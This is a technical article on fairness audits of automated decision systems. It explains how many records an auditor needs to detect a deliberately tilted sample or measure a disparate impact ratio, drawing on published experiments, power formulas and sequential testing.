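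If the auditee draws N honest candidates of m records each, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is at most N × exp(−mD). The authority can keep this chance below 5% by requiring more than ln(20N) ÷ D records.

| Candidates (N) | Records that keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 10 | 700 |
| 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,200 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidate samples adds only about 300 records to the requirement. Doubling the number of records squares the number of candidates that the auditee has to draw. An authority therefore needs more records when the auditee can choose among samples, but the increase is moderate.

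A lucky sample is also no harder to detect than a deliberately tilted one. Cover and Thomas show that when a large random sample lands in an unlikely set, it almost always resembles the closest mix in that set. The lender's lucky sample would therefore look much like its tilted one, and a test on group and decision would give similar results for both. With about 500 records or more, every sample with a ratio of 0.8 exceeds the chi-square test's 5% limit, however many candidates the auditee has tried, so the auditee would have to settle for a lower ratio.

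Choosing among samples helps the auditee more when the sample is smaller, or when the authority has no record of the decisions and cannot run that test. In the experiments by Lafargue and colleagues, finding a sample that improved the ratio and passed every test took about 11 draws on average, with a median of four. An authority should therefore not rely on a test's power against a single draw, since even a test that catches four in five tilted samples will probably miss at least one of the first four.

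### A theoretical limit on detection

Fukuchi and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that a carefully tilted sample is difficult to detect even in theory. They imagine a game in which somebody tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, gives a detector either m honest records or m tilted ones. The detector has to guess which it received. Its advantage is the difference between its probability of guessing correctly and one half:

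advantage = |probability of a correct guess − ½|

An advantage of 0 means that the detector does no better than random guessing, and 0.5 means that it is always right. If the detector uses a statistical test, its advantage is half the difference between the test's power and its false alarm rate. For the best test of the lender's records, the advantage is about 0.15 with 100 records, 0.37 with 400 and 0.45 with 700.

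Fukuchi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the advantage of a detector that uses the KS test on one numerical variable. They assume that the variable's values are not too tightly clustered around any point. For a variable with a normal distribution, the bound is

advantage ≤ m × W ÷ C + remainder

where W is a Wasserstein distance between honest and tilted samples, and C is a constant that reflects how spread out the values are. For other distributions, m may appear with a different power. The remainder vanishes quickly as m grows. For a tilt the size of the lender's, it is already about 0.002 with ten records. An auditee that makes W very small therefore makes the KS test nearly useless at a given sample size.

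The upper bound on the detector's advantage loosens as the sample grows. Suppose W ÷ C is 0.0005. With 200 records, the advantage can't exceed about 0.1, so the detector guesses correctly at most 60% of the time. With 1,000 records the bound is 0.5, which every detector satisfies anyway, and with 2,000 it is 1. This example holds W fixed for simplicity, but W compares whole samples and may change with the sample size m. A bound of 1 is consistent with the KS test catching every tilted sample of 2,000 records or none, so it isn't evidence that large samples fail. Showing that they succeed requires a lower bound on power, which the Chernoff–Stein lemma provides for tests on group and decision.

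The bound also covers only one kind of test, the KS test on a single variable. Fukuchi and colleagues argue that if an ideal detector with access to the true distribution cannot detect the fraud, no realistic detector can, but their theorem limits the ideal detector to this test. A KS test on the lender's decisions could not detect the tilt at any sample size.

The work of Fukuchi and colleagues points to a limit on what more records can achieve. In their simulated loan example, the detector's reference data contained no decisions, so D there measures the divergence between the people in the sample and the people in the reference data. They also simulated a lender whose decisions depend partly on chance, so that two applicants with the same income can get different answers. A sample of that lender's records can contain the right mix of people but the wrong mix of decisions. If the mix of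 people is exactly right, D is zero for an authority that can compare only people, and m × D stays at zero however many records it demands. Extra records would help that authority only if its reference data also included decisions.

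## What have experiments found at different sample sizes?

Lafargue and colleagues measured how far a manipulated sample can raise the disparate impact ratio without being detected when the authority holds the full data and runs all seven of their tests. They used seven datasets and two sample sizes. The larger sample left less room for manipulation on every dataset, but on three of them a manipulated sample of 4,000 records could still meet the 0.8 threshold and pass the tests.

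### Seven datasets at two sample sizes

The best-known dataset is Adult, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict who has a high income. Five others come from Folktables, a newer collection about the American population, and cover income, employment, residential mobility, travel time to work and public health coverage. The seventh is an artificially generated dataset on bank account fraud. The experiments used 5,000 records from Adult and 20,000 from each of the others.

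For each dataset, Lafargue and colleagues trained a simple neural network and audited its predictions as stand-ins for real decisions. They compared men and women in the Adult data, age groups in the mobility data, and people with and without disabilities in the employment and public coverage data. Retraining a network from a different random start sometimes changed the ratio by more than 0.1, so the experiments cover several datasets.

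In a first experiment, the simulated auditee tried to reach a ratio of 0.8 directly. The tests stopped it on the Adult, employment, mobility and public coverage datasets, but it succeeded on income, travel time and bank fraud. Lafargue and colleagues then lowered the target until samples began to pass the tests, and recorded the highest undetected ratio for each of eight methods of manipulating a sample. The table gives the highest ratio among the eight methods.

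| Dataset | Records (m) | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 500 and 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 2,000 and 4,000 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 2,000 and 4,000 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 2,000 and 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 2,000 and 4,000 | 0.32 | 0.35 | none |
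| Travel time | 2,000 and 4,000 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank fraud | 2,000 and 4,000 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

"None" means that no tilted sample both improved the ratio and passed every test. Some samples of 4,000 records would still score above 0.32, because about half of all honest samples exceed the true ratio by chance.

If the largest undetectable tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, doubling the sample should cut the excess over the true ratio to about 70% of its earlier value. The excess for income fell from 0.28 to 0.17, or to 61% of its earlier value. It fell to 63% for mobility and 69% for both travel time and bank fraud, although the bank fraud result is hard to interpret because a ratio cannot go above 1. The excess fell by half for Adult, which is more than the theory suggests, and by less than the theory suggests for employment. Overall, the results are close to the prediction,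 though this is a rough check because each dataset was tested at only two sizes.

For Adult, Lafargue and colleagues also plot the highest undetected ratio over a range of sample sizes to support their advice to demand larger samples. The ratio falls from 0.54 at 500 records to 0.42 at 1,000. If the excess kept shrinking with the square root of the sample size, the highest undetected ratio would be about 0.36 at 4,000 records. At about 200 records or fewer, a sample with a ratio of 0.8 could pass a chi-square test on group and decision.

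### What "undetected" means in these results

For each dataset, sample size, target ratio and tilting method, Lafargue and colleagues drew up to 100 samples and kept the highest ratio among those that passed every test. A ratio therefore needs only one passing sample to enter the table. If the tests catch 97% of the samples tilted to a certain ratio, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is still 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

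The figure of 0.54 for Adult therefore means that an auditee that can run the authority's tests in advance, and discard the samples that fail, can find a sample of 500 with that ratio that passes. The tests might still catch the great majority of such samples. An auditee that doesn't know which tests the authority will choose cannot screen its samples as well, so it runs a higher risk of being caught at the same ratio.

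These results are near worst cases for the authority, but they aren't upper limits. Lafargue and colleagues leave open whether their most successful way of tilting is the best possible one. More draws would probably add little, since stopping after ten samples instead of 100 would have given the same result in 95% of cases. The number of draws mattered more when the auditee had to pass only one test. In a check on two of the tests, a limit of 30 draws gave the same verdict as a limit of 1,000 in only 73% of cases. The first experiment had a limit of 30 draws, so some of the tilts counted as detected might have passed with more.

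Chance also affects the figures. Removing the two MMD tests can only make it easier to pass, so every ratio in the rerun without them should have stayed the same or risen. Several fell instead, one of them by 0.06, because the rerun used new random draws. For employment, the highest undetected ratios were 0.39 and 0.36 in the rerun, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 originally. Differences of a few hundredths in the table are therefore too small to interpret. The rise from 0.80 to 0.85 on bank fraud is also this small, but the ratio rose by 0.05 or 0.06 there for three different ways of tilting, which makes a real effect more likely.

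Some of the smaller gains may come as much from luck as from tilting. If the lender with a true ratio of 0.5 drew 100 honest samples of 2,000 records each, the highest ratio among them would typically be just over 0.6, a gain of about 0.1 from luck alone. Samples of 2,000 gained no more than this on employment, mobility and public coverage, where the gains were between 0.03 and 0.08. To separate the two effects, one would have to compare each figure in the table with the highest ratio among an equal number of honest samples that also passed the tests.

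### Where 4,000 records were too few

Two of the three datasets in which a manipulated sample could still pass at 4,000 records had original ratios close to the passing threshold. The auditee had to raise the ratio by 0.13 for income and 0.11 for travel time, compared with 0.50 for Adult. Lafargue and colleagues also simulated data with many combinations of group sizes and favourable rates, and again found that manipulation was harder to detect when the original ratio was higher.

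The lender with approval rates of 30% and 21% likewise needed about 7,300 records, nearly twice the larger sample here. The deception is also fairly small. If the better-treated group has a favourable rate of 30%, moving from 0.67 to 0.8 raises the other group's apparent rate from 20% to 24%. With 2,000 records, the income sample could reach 0.95, almost eliminating the apparent difference between the groups. The larger sample still allowed a false pass for income, but the groups could no longer be made to look close to equal.

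The bank fraud data began with a ratio of 0.35, far from the target. Only about 1% of cases are positive, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 20 of them, and the ratio depends on those 20 people. If the two groups are equal in size, an honest sample would have about 15 positive cases in one group and five in the other. A sample with ten in each has a ratio of 1, but differs from the honest one by only five cases in each group. Its chi-square total is 6.1, below the standard limit of 7.8, so it would pass the test.

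With 4,000 records, the authority expects about 30 positive cases in one group and ten in the other. Twenty in each would now score 12.2 and fail. But a sample with 22 and 18 has a ratio of 0.82 and scores 7.6, so it just passes. If the calculation allows for the sample being a fifth of the data, the highest ratio that passes is nearer 0.75. The calculation uses one test and assumes equal groups, but its results are close to the 1.00 and 0.80 that Lafargue and colleagues found. For a system with rare outcomes, the number of rare cases in the sample is a better measure of its strength than the number of records.

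The bank fraud result needs qualifying because the rare outcome in that dataset is a fraud alert, which is not a favourable decision. If the absence of an alert counts as the favourable decision, the two groups' rates are about 98.5% and 99.5%, and their ratio is 0.99 before any data is manipulated. The dataset is more useful as a model of systems in which the favourable outcome is rare, such as an employer that hires one applicant in a hundred.

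Lafargue and colleagues conclude that their tests remain effective in typical cases, such as when the auditee has to raise the ratio by at least 0.1 and at least 10% of decisions are positive. Their own results suggest that this is too optimistic for small samples. On Adult, where Fukuchi and colleagues put the share of high earners at 30% of men and 10% of women, the auditee could raise the ratio without failing a test by 0.24 in a sample of 500 records and by 0.12 in a sample of 1,000. The ratio stayed well below 0.8, so the auditee would still have failed the audit, but a gain of 0.24 would take an auditee that began at 0.6 past that threshold.

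### How well the KL divergence predicts the results

The strength of the evidence depends on m × D, where D is the KL divergence of the closest mix that reaches 0.8. Lafargue and colleagues report these divergences separately from their detection results, so the two can be compared. The table below uses the smallest reported divergence for group and decision on each dataset. It expresses each gain as a share of the distance from the true ratio to 0.8, so that datasets with different true ratios are comparable. For Adult with 500 records, that is (0.54 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30), or 48%.

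| Dataset | D | m × D, 10% sample | Share of the distance gained | m × D, 20% sample | Share of the distance gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coverage | 0.06 | 120 | 6% | 240 | none |
| Employment | 0.03 | 60 | 14% | 120 | 12% |
| Mobility | 0.02 | 40 | 23% | 80 | 14% |
| Adult | 0.02 | 10 | 48% | 20 | 24% |
| Income, travel time, bank fraud | below 0.005 | below 10 | over 100% | below 20 | 100% or more |

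At both sample sizes, the datasets fall in the order the theory predicts. Public coverage requires the largest change to reach 0.8, and it left the auditee the least room to manipulate the data undetected. The auditee succeeded on the three datasets with a divergence close to zero and on no others.

The Adult and mobility datasets have the same divergence to two decimals, but the Adult samples were a quarter of the size, and the auditee covered about twice as much of the distance. This fits the rule that quadrupling the number of records halves the tilt, and it shows why the comparison should account for sample size.

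The comparison is rough. The published divergences are rounded to two decimals, so the 0.02 for Adult could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025. The calculation also covers only group and decision, whereas the samples had to pass tests on every feature too. Still, the comparison suggests that an authority can estimate which audits will need large samples before running its own simulations.

### Portraits

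Lafargue and colleagues repeated the experiment on celebrity portraits, applying the tests to features learned by three neural networks. Sample size made a much larger difference here than on most of the tabular data. With a tenth of the images, 11 of the 12 combinations of tilting strategy and the two larger networks produced a sample that passed the tests with a ratio of at least 0.8. With a fifth of the images, none produced a passing sample with a ratio above 0.6.

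This fall is far steeper than the square-root rule predicts for a doubling of the sample size. It comes from a single collection of images, so the same improvement may not occur elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a sample much too small for an image system may become adequate fairly quickly as the authority requests more data.

### Why earlier experiments found detection so hard

In 2019, Fukuchi and colleagues concluded that it was very difficult in practice for an outsider to detect a biased sample. They ran one experiment on simulated data, using samples of 200 records, and two on real data, each using samples of 2,000. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

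The simulation modelled a lender that approved 70% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of about 0.71. The auditee held 1,000 records and disclosed 200. In the disclosed records, the demographic parity gap was less than ten percentage points, down from 20. The detector could compare incomes but not decisions, and it did no better than chance in the setting most favourable to the auditee.

An authority that knew all the lender's decisions would have had a good chance of catching the same tilt with 200 records. In that most favourable setting, the auditee aimed for an approval rate of 60% in both groups, so a typical sample of 100 people from each group would contain 60 approvals and 40 refusals per group. Based on the full data, the expected counts are 70 approvals and 30 refusals in the first group, and 50 of each in the second. The chi-square total is 8.8, which is above both the standard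 limit of 7.8 and the limit of about 6.3 that applies when a sample is a fifth of the data.

The first real dataset came from COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in Florida on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the program tended to give black defendants higher scores than white ones. Fukuchi and colleagues imagined a data owner who wanted to hide this by publishing 2,000 of 4,000 records. The detector had 1,278 other records with eight features, and measured the Wasserstein distance between these and the published records. At the owner's best setting, the samples chosen to hide the bias were no further from the detector's records than random samples were.

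The second real dataset was Adult, which Lafargue and colleagues later used, so the two studies can be compared. Fukuchi and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 records, applied it to 20,000 more and disclosed 2,000 of those. The detector could compare the disclosed records with the remaining 18,842, but again without the classifier's decisions. In one set of results, tilting reduced the gap between men and women from 18 percentage points to 7. The distance between the sample's features and the reference data was 23.6, compared with 22.2 for a random sample. On both real datasets, the detector used only the distance, without a formal test, because the available tests on several features at once were too weak.

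In the earlier study, manipulation was almost undetectable in samples of 2,000 Adult records. In the later study, no sample with a ratio above 0.54 passed, even with only 500 records. The authority in the later study knew the decision for every record in the full data. Raising the ratio on Adult to 0.8 requires the sample to diverge from the full data by about 0.02 in group and decision. With 2,000 records, that gives a chi-square total of around 80, ten times the limit. The detector in the earlier study could not calculate this total because its reference data contained no decisions. It could check only for side effects on age, education and other features, and the auditee had chosen its records to keep them small.

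Lafargue and colleagues tested this explanation fairly directly by running the 2019 method against an authority with the full data. The original program no longer worked with current software, so they updated it and checked that it gave nearly the same results. They then used it to draw 10,000 samples from the Adult dataset. Five passed all the tests, all with 500 records. None of the samples of 1,000 records passed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2019 method, which aims for equal rates and cannot target a ratio of 0.8 or less. Its samples therefore had to differ more from the full data, which made them easier to detect.

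## How can an auditor calculate the number of records to demand?

Lafargue and colleagues recommend "sufficiently large samples" but don't give a number. The right number differs from audit to audit. The auditor has to calculate how many records a representativeness test needs to have a good chance of flagging a manipulated sample, and how many are needed to estimate the ratio closely from an unmanipulated one, and should demand the larger number.

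### Starting from the smallest bias that matters

A power calculation gives the number of records that limits tampering. It has three steps:

1. Choose the smallest true bias that the auditee must not be able to hide, for example a ratio of 0.5 presented as 0.8.
2. Find D, the KL divergence between the full data and the closest mix that meets the pass mark.
3. Choose a false alarm rate and a power, and solve the power formula for m.

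The power formula rearranges to

m = (a + b)² ÷ (2D)

where a and b are the standard normal values for the false alarm rate and the power. For a 5% false alarm rate, a is 1.645. For 80% power b is 0.842, and for 95% power it is 1.645. The lender's number at 95% power is therefore 10.8 ÷ 0.0152, or about 710.

The table applies the formula to lenders with two equal groups, an approval rate of 30% in group A and a pass mark of 0.8. The last column allows for the lower power of the ordinary chi-square test on the four boxes.

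| True ratio | D | Best test, 80% power | Best test, 95% power | Chi-square test, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0076 | 410 | 710 | 1,100 |
| 0.6 | 0.0032 | 980 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| 0.7 | 0.0007 | 4,200 | 7,300 | 11,600 |

The ratio chosen in step 1 affects the number of records far more than the power does. Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number by 75%, but guarding against a true ratio of 0.7 instead of 0.5 multiplies it by ten.

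The calculation assumes that the authority can compare the sample with the full data, including the decisions, that the auditee doesn't choose among several draws, and that the authority runs one test at a 5% false alarm rate. If it runs seven tests and applies the Bonferroni correction, a rises to 2.45 and the lender's number to about 1,100, even for the best test.

A different calculation avoids that last assumption. Any sample that shows a ratio of 0.8 must differ from the full data by at least D, so its chi-square total is at least about 2 × m × D. The test therefore flags every such sample once

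m > chi-square limit ÷ (2D)

For the lender, this is 7.815 ÷ 0.0152, or about 510 records. That is enough for an authority that only wants to prevent a false pass. The table gives 1,100 records for an authority that also wants to catch the samples that fall short of 0.8 by chance, which are about half of those drawn from the tilted mix.

### Simulating the tests

The power formula covers tests on group and decision. For tests on every feature, or for several tests at once, the auditor can find the number by simulation:

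1. Take a dataset that resembles the auditee's. The full data are best, but records from an earlier audit or a public dataset can stand in for them.
2. Prepare a version of the data with its ratio shifted to the pass mark.
3. For a range of sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 records, draw honest samples and use them to set the limits of the chosen tests.
4. At each size, draw 1,000 samples from the shifted version and count how many fail at least one test.
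5. Take the smallest size at which that share reaches the required power.

The auditor should also count how many fresh honest samples fail at least one test. This gives the joint false alarm rate, which the power formula can't provide when the tests overlap.

Simulation replaces the formula's assumptions with others. The stand-in dataset must resemble the real one in approval rates, group sizes and features, and the auditor must guess how a dishonest auditee would shift the data. The guess matters because some shifts are much harder to detect than others. With 2,000 records of the income data, some of the eight methods that Lafargue and colleagues tried could not improve the ratio without failing a test, while another raised it to 0.95 undetected. An auditor should therefore simulate several kinds of shift and plan for the one that the tests detect least often.

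With 1,000 samples at each size, an estimated power of 95% has a chance error of about 1.4 percentage points either way, which is accurate enough for planning. Running time is a bigger obstacle. Each Wasserstein test on all features takes 32 seconds, so testing 1,000 samples of 4,000 records would take about nine hours. An auditor can save time by using the power formula first and simulating only a few sizes near its answer.

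### When the true rates are unknown

Both calculations require approval rates, which the auditor may not know until it has the records. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests taking the rates from the model's training data, earlier audits or a small pilot study.

A pilot gives a poor estimate of D, however. If the auditor draws 100 of the lender's records from each group, the standard deviation of the measured approval rate is 4.6 points for group A and 3.6 points for group B. The pilot could easily show rates of 27% and 18% instead of the true 30% and 15%, and the formula would then give 4,600 records. It could just as easily show 33% and 12%, which would give 270 records.

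Fixing the ratio in advance, as step 1 of the power calculation requires, removes most of this instability. Suppose the auditor guards against a true ratio of 0.5 and uses the pilot only to estimate group A's approval rate. An estimate of 27% then gives 820 records, and an estimate of 33% gives 630. The auditee should not select the pilot records, because it could choose ones that overstate group A's approval rate and so reduce the number it has to provide.

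An auditor without a pilot can plan for the worst case. For the demographic parity gap, that is an approval rate of 50% in both groups, where the chance error in each rate is largest. The number of records calculated for those rates is large enough for any system. For the disparate impact ratio, the number needed keeps rising as approvals become rarer, so the auditor has to assume a lowest plausible approval rate for each group. If those rates are 3% in group A and 1.5% in group B, the number of records is 9,000.

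An auditor may find it simpler to set the requirement in approvals rather than records. The original lender's 710 records contain about 160 approvals, and the more selective lender's 9,000 records contain about 200. For two equal groups and a true ratio of 0.5, an auditor could therefore demand randomly drawn records until they include 200 approvals, without knowing the approval rate beforehand.

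The auditor can also sample in stages, by taking a first batch, estimating the rates from it, recalculating the total and demanding the rest. Singh and colleagues warn that the final measurement can be biased when the size of the main sample depends on the first batch's results, and they recommend a published method of pooling the estimates from the two stages.

### How many records are needed to measure the gap?

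Even an auditee that draws its records honestly may provide too few for a reliable verdict. Singh and colleagues give formulas for this problem, in which the auditor tests whether the gap between two groups exceeds a tolerance. For the demographic parity gap,

n = (a + b)² × (v₁ ÷ s₁ + v₂ ÷ s₂) ÷ (gap − tolerance)²

Here v is a group's approval rate multiplied by its refusal rate, and s is the group's share of the sample. The gap is the one that the auditor wants to be able to detect. If the auditor can choose how many records to take from each group, the best shares are proportional to √v, and the formula becomes

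n = ((a + b) × (√v₁ + √v₂) ÷ (gap − tolerance))²

The tutorial sets a to 1.96 for a 5% false alarm rate and b to 0.84 for 80% power. For the lender's 15-point gap and a tolerance of zero, n is about 230, with 56% of the records from group A. A tolerance of five points raises n to about 520, because the gap now exceeds the tolerance by only ten points. These figures are slightly larger than necessary, because 1.96 is the value for a test that covers differences in both directions, and the tutorial's test covers only one. Using 1.645 instead would lower them by about a fifth.

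Singh and colleagues apply the formula to a model that predicts high incomes from American survey data. The model makes a positive prediction for about 35% of Black respondents and 44% of white respondents, and detecting that gap takes about 855 records, split almost equally between the groups. Because Black respondents make up only 7% of the data, the more general formula gives about 3,400 records for a simple random sample to detect the gap equally well.

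Other fairness measures can require far more records. For the same model, the groups differ by 11 points in how often the model correctly identifies people with high incomes. Detecting this difference takes 1,379 records, even though it is larger than the 9-point gap in positive predictions, because only people with high incomes provide evidence. Another measure differs by only 0.3 points between the groups and would need 846,671 records. An auditor has to decide which differences are worth detecting before applying the formula.

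### A guarantee that does not depend on the rates

The tutorial's formulas are approximations for large samples, and they require estimates of the approval rates. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, use a bound that avoids both problems. If an honest sample contains m₀ records from one group and m₁ from the other, the chance that it overstates the gap by more than ε is at most

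exp(−2 × m₀ × m₁ × ε² ÷ (m₀ + m₁))

This bound requires about 1,480 records per group to measure the gap to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual approximation, calculated with the lender's approval rates, requires about 520, but the bound's guarantee holds for any approval rates and any sample size.

The main results of Ajarra and Basu concern an auditor that wants to measure the gap for a whole set of models at once, because the owner may later replace one with another. For N models, they give a sample size on the order of

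(18 ÷ ε²) × ln(8N ÷ δ)

where δ is the acceptable chance of error. With ε and δ both at 0.05, and the constants taken at face value, this gives about 37,000 records for one model and 86,000 for a thousand. The constants are too cautious to be of much use in planning, but the formula does show that going from one model to a thousand little more than doubles the number.

For an infinite set of models, the auditor replaces N with the "SP dimension", a measure of how many different patterns of decisions the models can produce across the two groups. The number of records must grow at least in proportion to this dimension divided by ε², so no number is enough if the dimension is infinite.

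The upper limit for infinite sets also contains the factor 1 ÷ (s × (1 − s)), where s is one group's share of the sample. The factor is 4 when the groups are equal and about 11 when one group makes up a tenth of the sample. Ajarra and Basu therefore set a minimum number of records for each group, since a total could be met with very few records from the smaller group.

### What 700 records reveal about a ratio of 0.8

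The ratio is harder to measure than the gap. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove a general result from which an approximate confidence interval for the ratio follows. Statisticians usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, because chance errors in a ratio are roughly symmetrical there. The standard error is

SE of ln(ratio) = √((1 − pA) ÷ (nA × pA) + (1 − pB) ÷ (nB × pB))

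where p is a group's approval rate and n its number of records. To get a 95% interval, the auditor divides and multiplies the measured ratio by exp(1.96 × SE).

An auditor that demands 700 records from the lender has roughly a 95% chance of catching a tilt from 0.5 to 0.8 with the best test. If an honest company submits 700 records, 350 from each group, with approval rates of 25% and 20%, the ratio is 0.8. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is 0.141, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.61 to 1.06. The company may be well below the pass mark or may slightly favour group B.

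| Records, half from each group | 95% interval around a measured ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 700 | 0.61 to 1.06 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| 6,000 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 15,000 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

An auditor can expose a tilt with 700 records but can't settle whether a company passes, because the two tasks have different standards. Catching the tilt means distinguishing a ratio of 0.5 from one of 0.8, which takes about as many records in an honest sample. To show with 95% power that a lender with a true ratio of 0.5 is below 0.8, an auditor needs about 780 records from an honest sample, compared with 710 to catch the tilt. For a true ratio of 0.7, the auditor needs 7,400 records from an honest sample, compared with 7,300 to catch the tilt.

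An auditor may need more records to measure the ratio than to catch a tilt if it wants to measure differences smaller than the smallest tilt it wants to catch. For example, guarding only against tilts from 0.5 takes 710 records, but it takes 3,000 for a measured 0.8 to rule out a true ratio below 0.7, so an auditor that wants both should demand 3,000. Guarding against tilts from 0.7 takes 7,300 records, which is also enough for that measurement.

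If the interval contains the pass mark, the audit has not settled whether the model passes. The verdict may also depend on numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares audits of the same models run with different settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark, a tolerance of 0.05, changed with the settings, but none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The verdicts share records, so they are not independent evidence, but the pattern suggests that an auditor should report a verdict as unsettled when the interval contains the pass mark.

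### Setting the number for each group

An auditor who specifies only the total number of records can end up with very few from a smaller group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* illustrates this with a model for predicting acute kidney injury. A standard calculation gives a minimum of 511 patients, but a random sample of that size would contain only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

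If group B makes up a tenth of the lender's applicants, a simple random sample needs 2,100 records to reveal the tilt. If the auditor instead demands 350 records from each group, 700 are enough, the same total as for groups of equal size, and the interval around 0.8 is again 0.61 to 1.06. The groups' shares of this sample differ from their shares of the full data, so the authority has to compare the sample with the full data separately within each group.

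Some audits use fixed minimums. *Same Model, Different People* leaves groups with fewer than 100 records out of its comparison of selection rates. For error rates, a group also needs at least 30 people with a positive outcome and 30 with a negative one. Such minimums exclude the least reliable results, but they don't make the remaining ones precise. With 100 records from each group, the interval around a ratio of 0.8 runs from 0.48 to 1.34. Riley's *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* covers a related problem, testing medical prediction models on new patients. It advises against rules of thumb and recommends calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting.

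### Groups too small to judge

Some groups are so small that no pattern of decisions could prove unequal treatment. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the result is significant at the 5% level. This is because 0.9 to the power of 35 is about 0.025, so even with equal treatment there is a one-in-forty chance that all 35 would be refused. By the same reasoning, the lender, which refuses 77.5% of applicants, could refuse everyone in a group of 14 without producing a significant result. An employer that rejects 99% could do so with a group of more than 360.

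Ferrara (2026) places such groups in a "no-power zone" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work. Groups just outside this zone are still hard to judge, because only extreme treatment produces a significant result. For example, if the population's refusal rate is 50%, at least nine people in a group of ten have to be refused for the result to be significant.

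The ordinary confidence interval is also unreliable for small groups. If any of the four combinations of group and decision has fewer than 30 records, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method. It first assumes that all mixes of the four combinations are equally likely, then updates this assumption with the observed counts and simulates many possible values of the gap. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of those values. The lender's rarest combination, approved applicants from group B, reaches an expected count of 30 at 400 records.

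Audits often have too few records to detect unfairness reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical risk models, simulated 10,000 audits at each of several group sizes to estimate the power to detect an equalized odds difference of five points. Equalized odds compares groups on how often the model correctly flags patients who have the outcome and how often it wrongly flags those who don't. The simulations used a simple comparison of two proportions as a stand-in for this measure. Power was 15% with 1,000 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. *KAISEN* estimates that 80% power requires roughly 8,000 patients per group, but its own simulations suggest nearly 10,000. The median group in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

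*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. If 700 of the lender's records show a gap of 15 points, the interval runs from about 9 to 21 points and the score is 9. With only 100 records, 50 from each group, the interval around the same gap would include zero, so the score would be zero even though the group may still be treated unequally. An auditor should report such a group as unresolved and either collect more records or combine it with a similar group. Collecting more records is preferable where they exist, because combining groups can hide a difference between them.

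### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A fixed sample size has to be large enough for difficult cases, so it is larger than necessary for easy ones. A sequential test examines the records as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. With 5% false alarms and 5% misses, a sequential version of the best test for the lender's tilt would stop after about 350 records on average, half the fixed number.

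The auditor can't just repeat an ordinary test after every batch, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten equally spaced tests at the 5% level have a joint false alarm rate of about 19%. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) requires a sequential test to keep its false alarm rate at the chosen level however long it runs. In its method, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new record that the system is unfair, at odds that give no expected gain if the system is fair. If the system is fair, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop and declare a violation as soon as it does.

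In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance of five points. After each record, they find the explanation that best fits the data if the gap exceeds the tolerance, and the one that best fits if it doesn't. They declare a violation if the data are at least 16 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, and compliance if the data are at least 4.75 times as likely under the second as under the first. The audit ends without a verdict if neither happens within 4,000 records.

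Two neural networks were audited on each of two datasets, 20 times each. On the Adult data, where the gaps were about 17 points, the audits needed about 200 records on average and always reached the right verdict. On American survey data, where the gaps were about 9 points, they needed about 2,400 records on average, and between a quarter and a third ended without a verdict. Audits with a fixed sample of 4,000 records reached the right verdict in at least 95% of runs.

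The sequential audits did worst on equal opportunity in the Adult data, where the gaps were about 8 points. They reached the right verdict in only 20% to 30% of runs and no verdict in the rest, while the fixed sample was always right. The comparison favours the fixed sample, which contained all 3,362 eligible records and so could not be wrong about them. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also treat their stopping limits as working rules and don't guarantee a particular false alarm rate.

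Sequential testing is therefore most useful for exposing large violations with few records. The records must arrive in random order, since an auditee that controlled the order could put the most favourable ones first. The auditor should also set a maximum number of records in advance, and it is sensible to make this at least as large as the fixed number from the power calculation.

### A stricter pass mark for small samples

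When an auditor can't get enough records, it can ask for a better ratio. How much better depends on who should bear the risk of chance error. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between certifying a violation and screening for one. To certify, the auditor calculates a lower confidence bound for the gap and declares a violation only if that bound exceeds the tolerance. With 700 honest records and a measured gap of 15 points, the lower bound for the lender's gap is about 10 points, so the auditor could certify a violation if the tolerance were five points but not if it were 12. Screening accepts more false warnings to miss fewer violations.

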